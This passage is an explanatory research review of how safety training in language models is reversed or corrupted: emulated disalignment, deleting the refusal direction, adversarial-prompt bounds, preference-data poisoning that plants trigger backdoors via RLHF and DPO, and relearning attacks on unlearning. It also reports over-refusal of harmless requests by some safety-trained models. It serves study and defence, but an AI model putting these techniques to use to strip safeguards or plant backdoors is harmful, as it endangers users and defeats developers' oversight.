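Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful request with either "Sure" or "Sorry". The base model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the aligned model gives them 10% and 90%. With $\alpha = 1$, "Sure" gets a weight of 0.6² / 0.1 = 3.6 and "Sorry" gets 0.4² / 0.9 ≈ 0.18. After rescaling, the reversed model begins with "Sure" 95% of the time. If stronger safety training had cut the aligned model's probability of "Sure" to 1%, the reversed model would begin with "Sure" 99.6% of the time.

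In this example the paradox holds by construction. At $\alpha = 1$, the reversed model's log-probabilities differ from the base model's by the same amount as the aligned model's, but in the opposite direction. The further safety training moves a model from the base, the further the reversed model is from the base in the opposite direction.

A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and the aligned model avoids most of them for reasons unrelated to safety. If the example also included a nonsense word with a probability of 0.1% under the base model and 0.0001% under the aligned one, its weight would be 0.001² / 0.000001 = 1, and the reversed model would produce it about a fifth of the time. This probably helps explain why harmfulness in the experiments first rose with $\alpha$ and then fell.

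### What emulated disalignment achieved

Zhou and colleagues tested four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on 200 harmless and 200 harmful queries from each of three datasets, and two automatic classifiers judged the answers. The percentages below are the shares of harmful answers, averaged over all queries and both classifiers. The first two columns show results for models instructed to be malicious. The third column contrasts the base model under a malicious instruction with the same model under a benign one, and the last shows emulated disalignment.

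| Model family | Base model | Aligned model | Base contrasted with itself | Base contrasted with aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 19.5% | 5.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 21.3% | 2.1% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 15.3% | 11.1% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 27.4% | 9.0% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

Emulated disalignment nearly doubled the base models' harmfulness on average. The third column matters most for the paradox because it shows how harmful an attacker could make the output with the contrast trick alone, without an aligned model. Using the aligned model added another 6 to 10 percentage points. For Alpaca, the contrast trick alone produced about two thirds of the increase over the plain base model.

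The reversed Llama 2 also gave harmful answers to about 23% of the harmless queries from one dataset, which would make it less useful to someone who wanted a dependable assistant for fraud.

In a second, more direct test of the paradox, Zhou and colleagues used DPO to train a series of models from one base model, with increasingly strong safety training, and then reversed each one. The safer the aligned model was, the more harmful its reversal, and at most settings the reversed models were more harmful than models trained directly on the opposite reward. This pattern did not hold at the strongest settings, where the reversed models gave brief answers with little harmful content. Direct training produced much more harmful models at those settings, although a gentler reversal still had some effect.

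In this experiment, the paradox holds across a wide range of alignment strengths, but not all of them. The attacker also needs both models' full probabilities over the vocabulary, and the two vocabularies have to match.

The base model doesn't have to be the one the aligned model was trained from. Contrasting the base version of Llama 1 with the aligned Llama 2 produced harmful answers 33.5% of the time, slightly more than contrasting it with its own aligned version. Withholding a base model therefore gives incomplete protection if another public model shares its vocabulary. Withholding the full token probabilities protects better. Some commercial services reveal probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether those would be enough for the attack.

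### The refusal direction

Someone with only the aligned model's weights can instead delete its refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The difference between the averages is a direction in the space of activations, and removing it means replacing each activation vector $v$ with

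$$v' = v - (v\cdot u)\,u,$$

where $u$ is the direction scaled to length one. If $u$ happened to point along the first coordinate, this would set that coordinate to zero and leave all the others unchanged. Models treated this way stop refusing most harmful requests. Adding the direction instead makes them refuse harmless ones.

The procedure barely changed scores on standard tests, except on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Careless versions can do far more damage to ordinary ability, as with the modified Ministral models that could barely do arithmetic. An attacker can also build the deletion into the weights, so that other people can download the result and run it like any other model. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) applied this version to an open-weight model with 320 billion parameters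 and documented where the method stops working.

Later work found more structure in refusal than the single direction in Arditi and colleagues' title. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline, including hate speech, requests with missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. Most of these directions were only moderately similar to each other. Deleting the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined 30% to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete or asked for something they couldn't do. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusals of every kind. These differences mostly don't matter to an attacker who only wants to remove safety refusals.

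Deleting the refusal direction is also weaker than the operation West and Aydin describe. The edited model answers harmful requests it would have declined, but its values aren't reversed, and it has no new tendency to steer an innocent conversation towards harm.

Defenders use both tools to strengthen alignment. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) amplifies the refusal direction to make a model safer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) contrasts a base model with its aligned version, as Zhou and colleagues do, but penalises the tokens the base model favours.

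### A theorem about adversarial prompts

Most users of commercial models can only send text. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, text alone is enough to bring out any bad behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible.

They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. The theorem has three assumptions:

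- The ill-behaved source has some weight $w$ in the mixture, which may be tiny but isn't zero.
- The two sources stay distinguishable. However much text the ill-behaved source has already written, its next sentence differs from what the well-behaved source would write by more than a fixed amount $d$, measured as a KL divergence.
- The ill-behaved source behaves badly after every prompt. On a scale from −1 to +1, its average score is never above some negative number.

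Under these assumptions there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score down to within $\varepsilon$ of that negative number, or below it. The number of sentences it needs is at most

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{w} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

The proof works because a model continues text like the source that seems to have produced it. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved source multiplies the odds in that source's favour by about $e^{d}$, so that source soon dominates even if its initial weight $w$ is very small.

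Better alignment can raise or lower the bound. Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Llama models that $\log(1/w)$ lies between 18 and 30 and $d$ between 5 and 20. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\log(1/w) = 20$ and $d = 5$, the bound is 4.7 sentences. Raising $\log(1/w)$ to 30 makes the ill-behaved source about 22,000 times rarer but raises the bound only to 6.7 sentences. If the same training also raised $d$ to 20, the bound would fall to 1.7 sentences.

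The paradox therefore holds only if alignment training increases $d$ by enough to outweigh the fall in $w$. Wolf and colleagues found a hint of this when they estimated $d$ to be about five times higher for an RLHF-trained Llama 2 model than for a pretrained one, but they leave the effect of RLHF as an open conjecture. West and Aydin overstate this work when they cite it as theoretical and empirical evidence for their dilemma.

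The proof draws its prompt from the ill-behaved source, which nobody can extract from a real model. Wolf and colleagues instead fine-tuned a separate model as a stand-in for their experiments, and a few sentences of its text were enough to make Llama 2 13B behave contrary to traits such as agreeableness. An attacker with such a stand-in already has a badly behaved model, though perhaps a less capable one than the target. The theorem also covers only the next sentence the model produces and doesn't account for filters outside the model. Its first assumption is harder to avoid, because safety training with a KL penalty makes harmful answers rare without eliminating them.

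### Does stronger alignment make reversal easier?

West and Aydin argue that alignment training separates harmful behaviour more cleanly from the rest of the model, and that cleaner separation makes the behaviour easier to flip. Recent experiments support the first claim better than the second.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues looked for parameters that matter for producing harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026). Setting 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters to zero (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduced harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks. The models kept most of their other abilities, but they became worse at following instructions and refused too often.

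The separation was much clearer in aligned models than in pretrained ones. Across training checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, removing harmful answers without relying on refusals became possible only at the DPO stage. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish the effect of alignment from that of additional training. Still, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, didn't show the separation after they disabled its refusals.

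This is good evidence that preference training reorganises a model in roughly the way the paradox requires. But Orgad and colleagues used the separation to remove harmful behaviour, so a clean boundary can also help the defender. Fine-tuning on harmful examples restored much of that behaviour, so the defence isn't permanent.

The second step works less well. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) studied models that take both images and text, using inputs that are harmful only in combination. Directions in the models' activations distinguished these inputs from harmless ones fairly well: given one of each, they would rank the pair correctly at least 80% of the time. Yet the models still gave safe responses when the researchers deleted these directions, so their refusals didn't depend on them. Related work from 2025, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found that text models encode whether a request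 is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. An attacker can therefore find a direction that separates harmful inputs from harmless ones without finding the one that controls the model's behaviour.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested the geometry behind West and Aydin's steering example and found no correlation between how far apart a steering vector placed two behaviours and how well it controlled them. Steering remains a concern as an attack, however, because hallucination, deception and power-seeking were among the easiest behaviours to amplify in the same study.

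How developers train refusal may matter more than how strongly they train it. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment that taught models longer refusals, which spread the safety signal over many tokens. Deleting the refusal direction then worked much less well, so the stronger alignment was harder to reverse.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models with 8 or 9 billion parameters: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning about safety, and ORPO, the preference method that Zhang and colleagues found effective for removing safety training. The ORPO version of Gemma 2 was by far the safest of the three, with jailbreaks succeeding 3.4% of the time, compared with 44.2% after supervised fine-tuning. But it also refused 31% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.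 Steering it away from refusal cut this to 20% and raised successful attacks only marginally. The paradox would predict a larger rise, although the team was trying to reduce excessive caution and an attacker would steer the model more strongly.

The effect also depended on the base model. Steering along the refusal direction barely changed Gemma 2's score on a general-knowledge test, but it reduced Llama 3.1's score to zero or close to it after each of the three kinds of training.

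Almost all of these experiments require the model's weights or its full output probabilities. An attacker targeting a commercial model that returns only text can use only prompts and value editors. The link between those attacks and better alignment rests on Wolf and colleagues' conjecture and on West and Aydin's reasoning. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), published two years after West and Aydin's article, still describes the paradox as something they argue.

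## Corrupting the preference data that developers rely on

An adversary who has neither a model's weights nor a fine-tuning account may still be able to tamper with the judgments that a developer trains on. In this attack, called preference poisoning, the developer runs its normal safety training on data that includes false labels. Preference poisoning is harder than retraining a model directly, because the attacker controls only a small part of the data and none of the training process. If it works, however, it corrupts the developer's own model, which all of the developer's users rely on.

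### Where outsiders can reach the data

Developers pay crowd workers to compare answers, and some workers could be dishonest. In a dataset Anthropic published in 2022, the person who wrote each prompt also ranked the two answers to it. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, point out that a developer can't catch a malicious worker just by looking for harmful prompts, because refusal training needs them.

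Ordinary users also supply labels when they rate a chatbot's answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much damage one user could do with votes alone. Because users can't write the model's answers, an attacker asks it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one. The team trained on simulated votes with KTO, a preference method that learns from single ratings instead of pairs. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr endorsed claims about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before.

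Results on open-ended questions were mixed. Zephyr wrote insecure code in 60% of its solutions, but at this scale it kept its original answers about the invented animal and about false financial news. In a preliminary run where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, 16% of its open-ended answers contained the planted content.

Public datasets give an attacker more control, because whoever publishes one can choose every prompt, answer and label. Developers often judge a dataset by whether it improves benchmark scores, but a poisoned dataset can pass that test. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained with DPO on data that was 10% poisoned still improved on the ordinary benchmark.

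Using automated judges removes the risk of dishonest workers, but an attacker could try to corrupt the judge instead. A reward model is one such judge, and it is easy to corrupt.

### A false label in RLHF

Most of this research concerns backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a secret word. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary safety tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

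Rando and Tramèr tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model give harmful answers on any subject. They took about 42,500 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, added a trigger to the prompts in a random subset, and swapped the labels in that subset so that the more harmful answer was marked as preferred. Then they ran the whole RLHF process on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

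The reward model was the easier part to corrupt. When trained on clean data, the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher 73% of the time. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, or about 210, that figure fell to 42.5% with the trigger present and was 74.5% without it. At 5% poisoning, the figure with the trigger fell to 28%.

The language model was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used in RLHF, and the backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. This is partly because the language model writes its own answers at this stage. The attacker can't supply harmful ones, and the reward model can reinforce them only if the language model produces them. A lightly poisoned reward model also scores harmful answers only slightly higher, which changes the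 language model's behaviour very little.

Poisoning 3% of the preference data was enough to create a backdoor when PPO went through the data twice, though the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough when all the poisoned prompts were about murder, but that backdoor did not extend far beyond the topic. With 5% of the data poisoned at random, the trigger worked even on topics the attacker had not poisoned. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not generalize this way, so reinforcement learning made the backdoor broader, although it also made it harder to create.

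The 5% threshold depends on the set-up. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer reused prompts in both stages, which favours the attacker. But they worked with existing prompts and answers, whereas a real attacker could write prompts tailored to the target model.

### The shorter path through DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, so a swapped label directly makes the loss favour the harmful answer, even if the model would never have written it. An attacker could therefore need fewer false labels than when a separate reward model is used, especially if the attacker chooses which labels to falsify.

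In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, using the same Anthropic comparisons. Some attacks added a trigger and swapped the labels, while others only swapped the labels. The researchers chose which pairs to poison either at random or by several measures of influence. The most effective measure was the margin by which a model trained on the clean data preferred the response originally labeled as better.

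They judged success on 200 test prompts in two ways. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and a reward model trained on clean data measured how much worse the answers became when the trigger was present. The table gives the results for Llama 2 after five passes through the data. Higher numbers mean a more successful attack.

| Share poisoned | GPT-4 rating, random pairs | GPT-4 rating, selected pairs | Reward drop, random pairs | Reward drop, selected pairs |
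|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

Poisoning a selected 0.5% of the preference pairs did as much harm as poisoning 4% at random, according to GPT-4's ratings. By the reward model's scores, the selected 0.5% did somewhat less harm than the random 4%, but still far more than poisoning 0.5% at random.

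Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast their 0.5% with a minimum of 4% for PPO. They didn't run PPO themselves but took the figure from Rando and Tramèr, whose threshold was 5%, or 3% in the special cases. With randomly chosen pairs, DPO also needed 4% to 5%, so the large gap between the methods comes from selecting which pairs to poison. Rando and Tramèr had tried selecting the pairs with the largest difference in reward, but it helped little. This is reasonable evidence that DPO is more vulnerable to an attacker who can choose the pairs, but the two teams trained their models differently, and neither study compared the algorithms under identical conditions.

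Few attackers could select pairs this way, because it requires the clean dataset and a model trained on it. A dataset's publisher would have both, but a crowd worker wouldn't. The best pairs also differ between models. Llama 2's best pairs had almost no overlap with those of the other models, and Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%. Without a trigger, even selected pairs had to make up about 25% of the data for the attack to work. The longer preprint of this work, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2024), calls trigger attacks less practical because the annotator must be able to alter prompts. However, the workers behind Anthropic's dataset wrote their own prompts.

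*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) helps explain why selection matters. It uses a simplified model in which fixed features of an answer determine its probability. In this model, swapping one label changes the training gradient by the same amount at every point in training. The gradients from the original and swapped labels point in opposite directions, and their weights always add up to 1, as in the earlier worked example of DPO, so the change depends only on $\beta$ and on how the two answers differ. In this setting, reversing the pairs with the largest clean margin pushes most directly against what the model learned from the clean data. That probably accounts for much of the effect Pathmanathan and colleagues found.

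Other results suggest that DPO is not always the more vulnerable method. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) compare DPO and RLHF theoretically and conclude that the further the attacker's target is from the reference model, the more DPO tends to stay near the reference, relative to RLHF. In the BenchDoor experiment, Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B learned to rank 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs as the attacker wanted, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts. One possible reason is that DPO trains only the margin between two answers. Hillel and colleagues also repeated their attack with DPO and reported 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones, which they call comparable to KTO, although the effect is much weaker.

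### Does the number or the share matter?

Large datasets protect developers from poisoning if an attacker must corrupt a fixed share of the data, but not if a fixed number of examples is enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a fixed number was enough in pretraining. In their experiments, 250 documents planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish. This worked on every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over twenty times more clean data than the smallest. They saw the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack.

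There is less evidence for preference training. Hillel and colleagues found that 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones raised agreement with false financial news from 34% to 73% in multiple-choice questions. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models and found a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share and the attack's effect. Larger models were not always more resistant. But in a dataset of fixed size, the number and share of poisoned examples rise together, so a trend like this can't separate their effects.

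Theory favours the share, at least when the attacker wants to change the model's behaviour as a whole. Yang and colleagues prove that the number of swapped labels must be at least

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the model the attacker wants, and so measures how strongly the clean data pull away from it. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a pull of 200, the attacker needs at least 1,000 swaps. Doubling the dataset with similar comparisons roughly doubles the pull, and the minimum rises to 2,000. Nika and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for injected pairs.

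These findings may be compatible. Clean comparisons counteract an attack when they contradict it, but ordinary data contain no examples of a secret trigger or an invented animal. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this explains their own result, since most clean feedback concerns other matters and doesn't cancel the poisoned signal.

Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model that had been instructed to answer in German. Every prompt in this set mentioned the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 similar lists without the name or the German instruction to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. In a dataset of fixed size, the effect was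 strongest with 30% poisoned data and vanished when all the data were poisoned. The contrast with clean examples seems to let the model connect the behaviour to the name. Researchers would need to repeat this supervised fine-tuning experiment with preference data, but the result counts against any rule for predicting a backdoor's strength from the number or share of poisoned examples alone.

### Filters and robust losses

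The easiest defences change how developers collect the data. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write a prompt and another rank the answers, so that a worker who plants a trigger no longer controls the label. Using different prompts for the reward model and for reinforcement learning would also remove an assumption their attack depends on.

Filtering the finished dataset has worked poorly. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three methods from image classification, which look for poisoned examples by their internal representations, gradients or unusually high loss. All three missed most of the poison. Removing examples with unusually low loss caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs when the attacker had selected them deliberately, but did badly when they were chosen at random. Searching for a suspicious word may not help either, since *GREAT* (2025) builds triggers from a type of emotional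 wording and tests them on phrases absent from the poisoned data. The result from Clarke and colleagues also means that an auditor who trains a test model on a suspect batch alone may see no effect.

*SAFER* (2025) finds interpretable features related to safety in the reward model and uses them to detect doubtful labels. The same analysis can identify which few labels an attacker should change, and the researchers use it this way to demonstrate the vulnerability.

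A developer can also change the loss so that false labels do less damage. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai remove the pairs whose labels would affect training most if swapped. They can calculate this effect without knowing which labels are false, because swapping a label reverses the direction of the difference between two answers but doesn't change its size. Another version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

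They tested the defence on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels swapped, and measured the KL divergence from a model trained on clean data. Against an attack on the most influential pairs, removal cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a particular target model, the divergence was 0.118, only 9% lower than the 0.130 for DPO with the same added penalty for moving away from the reference model. The developer also has to guess the maximum number of false labels, and loses the guarantee if the guess is too low or discards good data if it is too high. The main tests used simple models rather than full language models. When the attacker swapped fewer labels, the defence could do more harm than good, which is a serious limitation because the backdoor attacks described above need only 0.5% to 5% of the data.

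### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports a real attack on the preference data of a commercial model. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no one has tried, because a successful backdoor would leave the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 account of excessive flattery in GPT-4o as a sign of the risks of learning from user feedback, but the flattery was accidental.

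Each route has different practical obstacles. Poisoning 5% of Anthropic's comparisons would take about 2,100 false labels, which Rando and Tramèr consider possibly impractical. A user could cast 100 dishonest votes fairly easily, but the votes would have to get past any filtering the company applies. Hillel and colleagues informed major providers of their attack but could not test those safeguards. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the infiltration of data contractors less than the poisoning of web pages. Their own experiments did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic safety training.

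## Unlearning by preference training and how it is undone

A model that refuses a harmful request usually still contains the information needed to answer it, so an attacker who removes the refusal can get that information. Unlearning is training that aims to remove the information as well. Developers also want to use it to delete personal data and copyrighted text, and a government could use it to delete any information it dislikes.

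The usual set-up has a forget set, which holds the material to remove, and a retain set of ordinary material that the model should go on handling well. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. The retain loss is often just the ordinary text-prediction loss. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss, and several leading ones borrow it from preference training.

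### Forgetting as a preference

The crudest forget loss is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to lower $\log \pi(y\mid x)$ for each answer in the forget set. A log-probability has no lower bound, so training can keep lowering it long after the answer has become improbable, and the damage spreads to other outputs. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. When asked which award a writer had won, a model trained by gradient ascent with a retain term replied "Sorry" and then "Christmas" over and over.

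DPO is gentler. The forgotten answer $y_f$ becomes the rejected one, and a stock reply $y_0$ such as "I don't know" becomes the preferred one. With $h(y)$ again standing for the log-ratio between the model in training and the reference, here the model before unlearning, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_0) - h(y_f)\,]\big).$$

Qin and colleagues warn that training a model to give stock replies often causes catastrophic forgetting, the loss of knowledge the model should have kept. This probably happens because the training rewards the same short reply on every prompt in the forget set, and the model begins to give it on other prompts too.

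Negative preference optimization (NPO) drops the preferred answer and keeps only the penalty:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,h(y_f)\big).$$

This loss can't fall below zero, and its updates shrink as the answer becomes less likely. Each update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2\sigma(\beta h(y_f))$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this weight falls from 1 at the start ($h = 0$) to 0.54 when the answer is about 22,000 times less likely ($h = -10$), and to 0.013 at $h = -50$.

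NPO is more stable than gradient ascent for this reason, but its loss doesn't specify what the model should say instead. In examples from Qin and colleagues, an NPO-trained model answered a question about an award with a string of "hopefully" and "nor", and it gave the wrong name for an author in the retain set. Their method trains the model to prefer one next-token distribution to another, so nobody has to write a replacement answer. It scored 0.86 for forgetting on one TOFU setting, against 0.45 for the best competing method.

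### Why a rare answer is not a deleted one

Both preference losses depend only on the probability the model assigns to a text, so training can make an answer rare by changing how the last few layers turn activations into next-token scores, while the earlier layers still retrieve the fact.

Suppose a model gives the right next token a probability of 90%. Lowering that token's score by 7 cuts the probability to under 1%, and raising it by 7 restores the 90%. Nothing else in the model has to change. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about real models, that a small update near the output can cause a sharp drop in accuracy that looks like lost knowledge.

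Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO and NPO make toxic text less likely but leave intact the internal features behind it, which a simple classifier can still detect. Their alternative, REPO, uses the same pairs of better and worse continuations. It trains a small classifier to tell toxic from harmless text by the language model's internal activations, and trains the language model to make that classifier fail. A penalty keeps the language model's behaviour on harmless text steady.

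On GPT-2 Small, REPO cut the average toxicity score on the toxic examples to 0.096, compared with 0.139 for NPO and 0.151 for DPO. The team then tried to undo the unlearning by fine-tuning the models on either 10 toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones, and reports that REPO resisted attacks that undid the other methods. The models were small, with at most 2 billion parameters. Toxicity is also closer to a style than to a body of knowledge, so the result may not carry over to unlearning facts.

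### Relearning from a few dozen examples

Relearning is further training that restores unlearned knowledge. The attacker needs the model's weights, or access to a service that will fine-tune the model, and usually a small sample of the unlearned material.

In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) measured how few examples are needed to undo unlearning. They used NPO to make the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr forget the material behind WMDP-Bio, a four-way multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Then they fine-tuned it on a few examples from the forget set. The table gives its accuracy on WMDP-Bio afterwards, where guessing scores 25%. The last column shows the results with their defence, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM).

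| Relearning | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| One pass over 20 examples | 43% | 30% |
| One pass over 40 examples | 61% | 50% |
| One pass over 60 examples | 63% | 55% |
| Three passes over 20 examples | 63% | 41% |

A single pass over 20 examples restored only part of the lost accuracy. Forty examples, or a second pass over the same 20, nearly returned the model to its original score. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this benchmark, so a model could reach 43% without knowing any biology. The scores above 60% are harder to explain that way.

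SAM trains the model to stay forgetful even after a small change to its weights. Instead of minimising the forget loss at the current weights $\theta$, it minimises the worst value nearby:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the weights and $\rho$ limits its size. For small $\rho$ the inner maximum is roughly $L_{\text{forget}} + \rho\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{forget}}\rVert$, so SAM in effect penalises steepness. Relearning descends a loss opposed to the forget loss, so a flat region gives it less slope to follow. The defence reduced accuracy on a general-knowledge test only slightly, from 44% with plain NPO to 42%.

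SAM slows relearning but doesn't stop it, since 60 examples still took the defended model to 55%. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) continued SAM training on a benchmark of book passages, and performance on the retained material fell close to zero. They also found that plain NPO took more than 100 relearning steps to reverse when the forget set was news articles, so the speed of recovery varies with the material.

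### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if a short round of relearning restores the forgotten material, and catastrophic if the model also loses material it should have kept. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

The main experiments tried to make Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, forget computer code and abstracts of scientific papers. After a single removal request, relearning often brought accuracy on that material back to about 77%, compared with 78.9% originally. Other experiments processed 100 requests one after another, as a company might over a model's lifetime. In those, accuracy fell to zero with gradient ascent at moderate strength.

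The team then tried to recover the material without retraining. They stored the weights at lower precision, rephrased the questions, added a jailbreak prompt and supplied five examples from the forget set. None of these attempts raised accuracy above 0.03%, but relearning restored it to 78.2%. In a further test they varied the source and amount of the relearning data, measuring the amount against the size of the forget set:

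| Amount of data | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Unrelated text can't teach a model the contents of the forget set, so most of what came back must already have been in the weights. But this model's performance had collapsed on all tasks, so part of the recovery was probably in its general language ability.

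The collapse also makes the failed attempts less reassuring, because even a clever prompt won't recover much from a model that can no longer produce sensible text. Prompts did better on models that still worked. Fan and colleagues found that optimised adversarial prompts substantially weakened NPO's unlearning, although SAM held up against the same prompts.

Forgetting became irreversible under aggressive unlearning, but the model usually broke too. After 100 requests at the harshest setting, a model unlearned by gradient ascent recovered to only 2.1% accuracy on the forgotten material and 1.8% on the retained material. NPO did less damage at that setting and was partly reversible, with accuracy on the forgotten material rising from 37.8% to 57.0%. At a moderate setting, relearning brought an NPO model to 82.7%, above its score before unlearning.

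Changes in a model's activations gave some indication of whether it would recover. Xu and colleagues measured how far unlearning had moved Yi-6B's activations, averaged over its layers. The distance was roughly 10 to 32 in the gradient-ascent runs that later recovered and about 133 in those that didn't. Accuracy before relearning was close to zero in several runs of both kinds, so it could not be used to tell them apart.

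Xu and colleagues found one case that came close to the ideal, using a method that updates only the most influential parameters. Accuracy on the forgotten material fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning raised it only to 31.5%. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and "seemingly" matters because the relearning data were unrelated to the forgotten material. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough for recovery. Accuracy on the retained material also fell by 14 points, a large loss for forgetting that was not tested against relearning on related data.

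### What the refusals give away

Unlearning can leak information even if the answers stay hidden, because declining a few questions while handling most others normally singles out those few. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, tested whether an outsider could work out which questions a developer had tried to remove, given only the model's text replies and some of the questions it still answers.

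The experiments covered DPO, NPO and LUNAR, which redirects a model's activations towards those it produces for questions it can't answer. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the questions came from three benchmarks. The attack identified the forgotten subject in every run that had only one. It also reconstructed between 86% and 95% of the forgotten questions, depending on the benchmark.

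| Unlearning method | Share of forgotten questions found | Share of reconstructed questions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 97% | 59% |
| NPO | 94% | 53% |
| LUNAR | 78% | 80% |

Even thorough suppression of the answers did not protect against the attack. On one benchmark, NPO left no overlap between the model's replies and the forgotten answers, yet the attack recovered 96% of the questions. The preference methods seem to spread refusals more widely around the forgotten material, which makes that material easier to find but produces more false leads.

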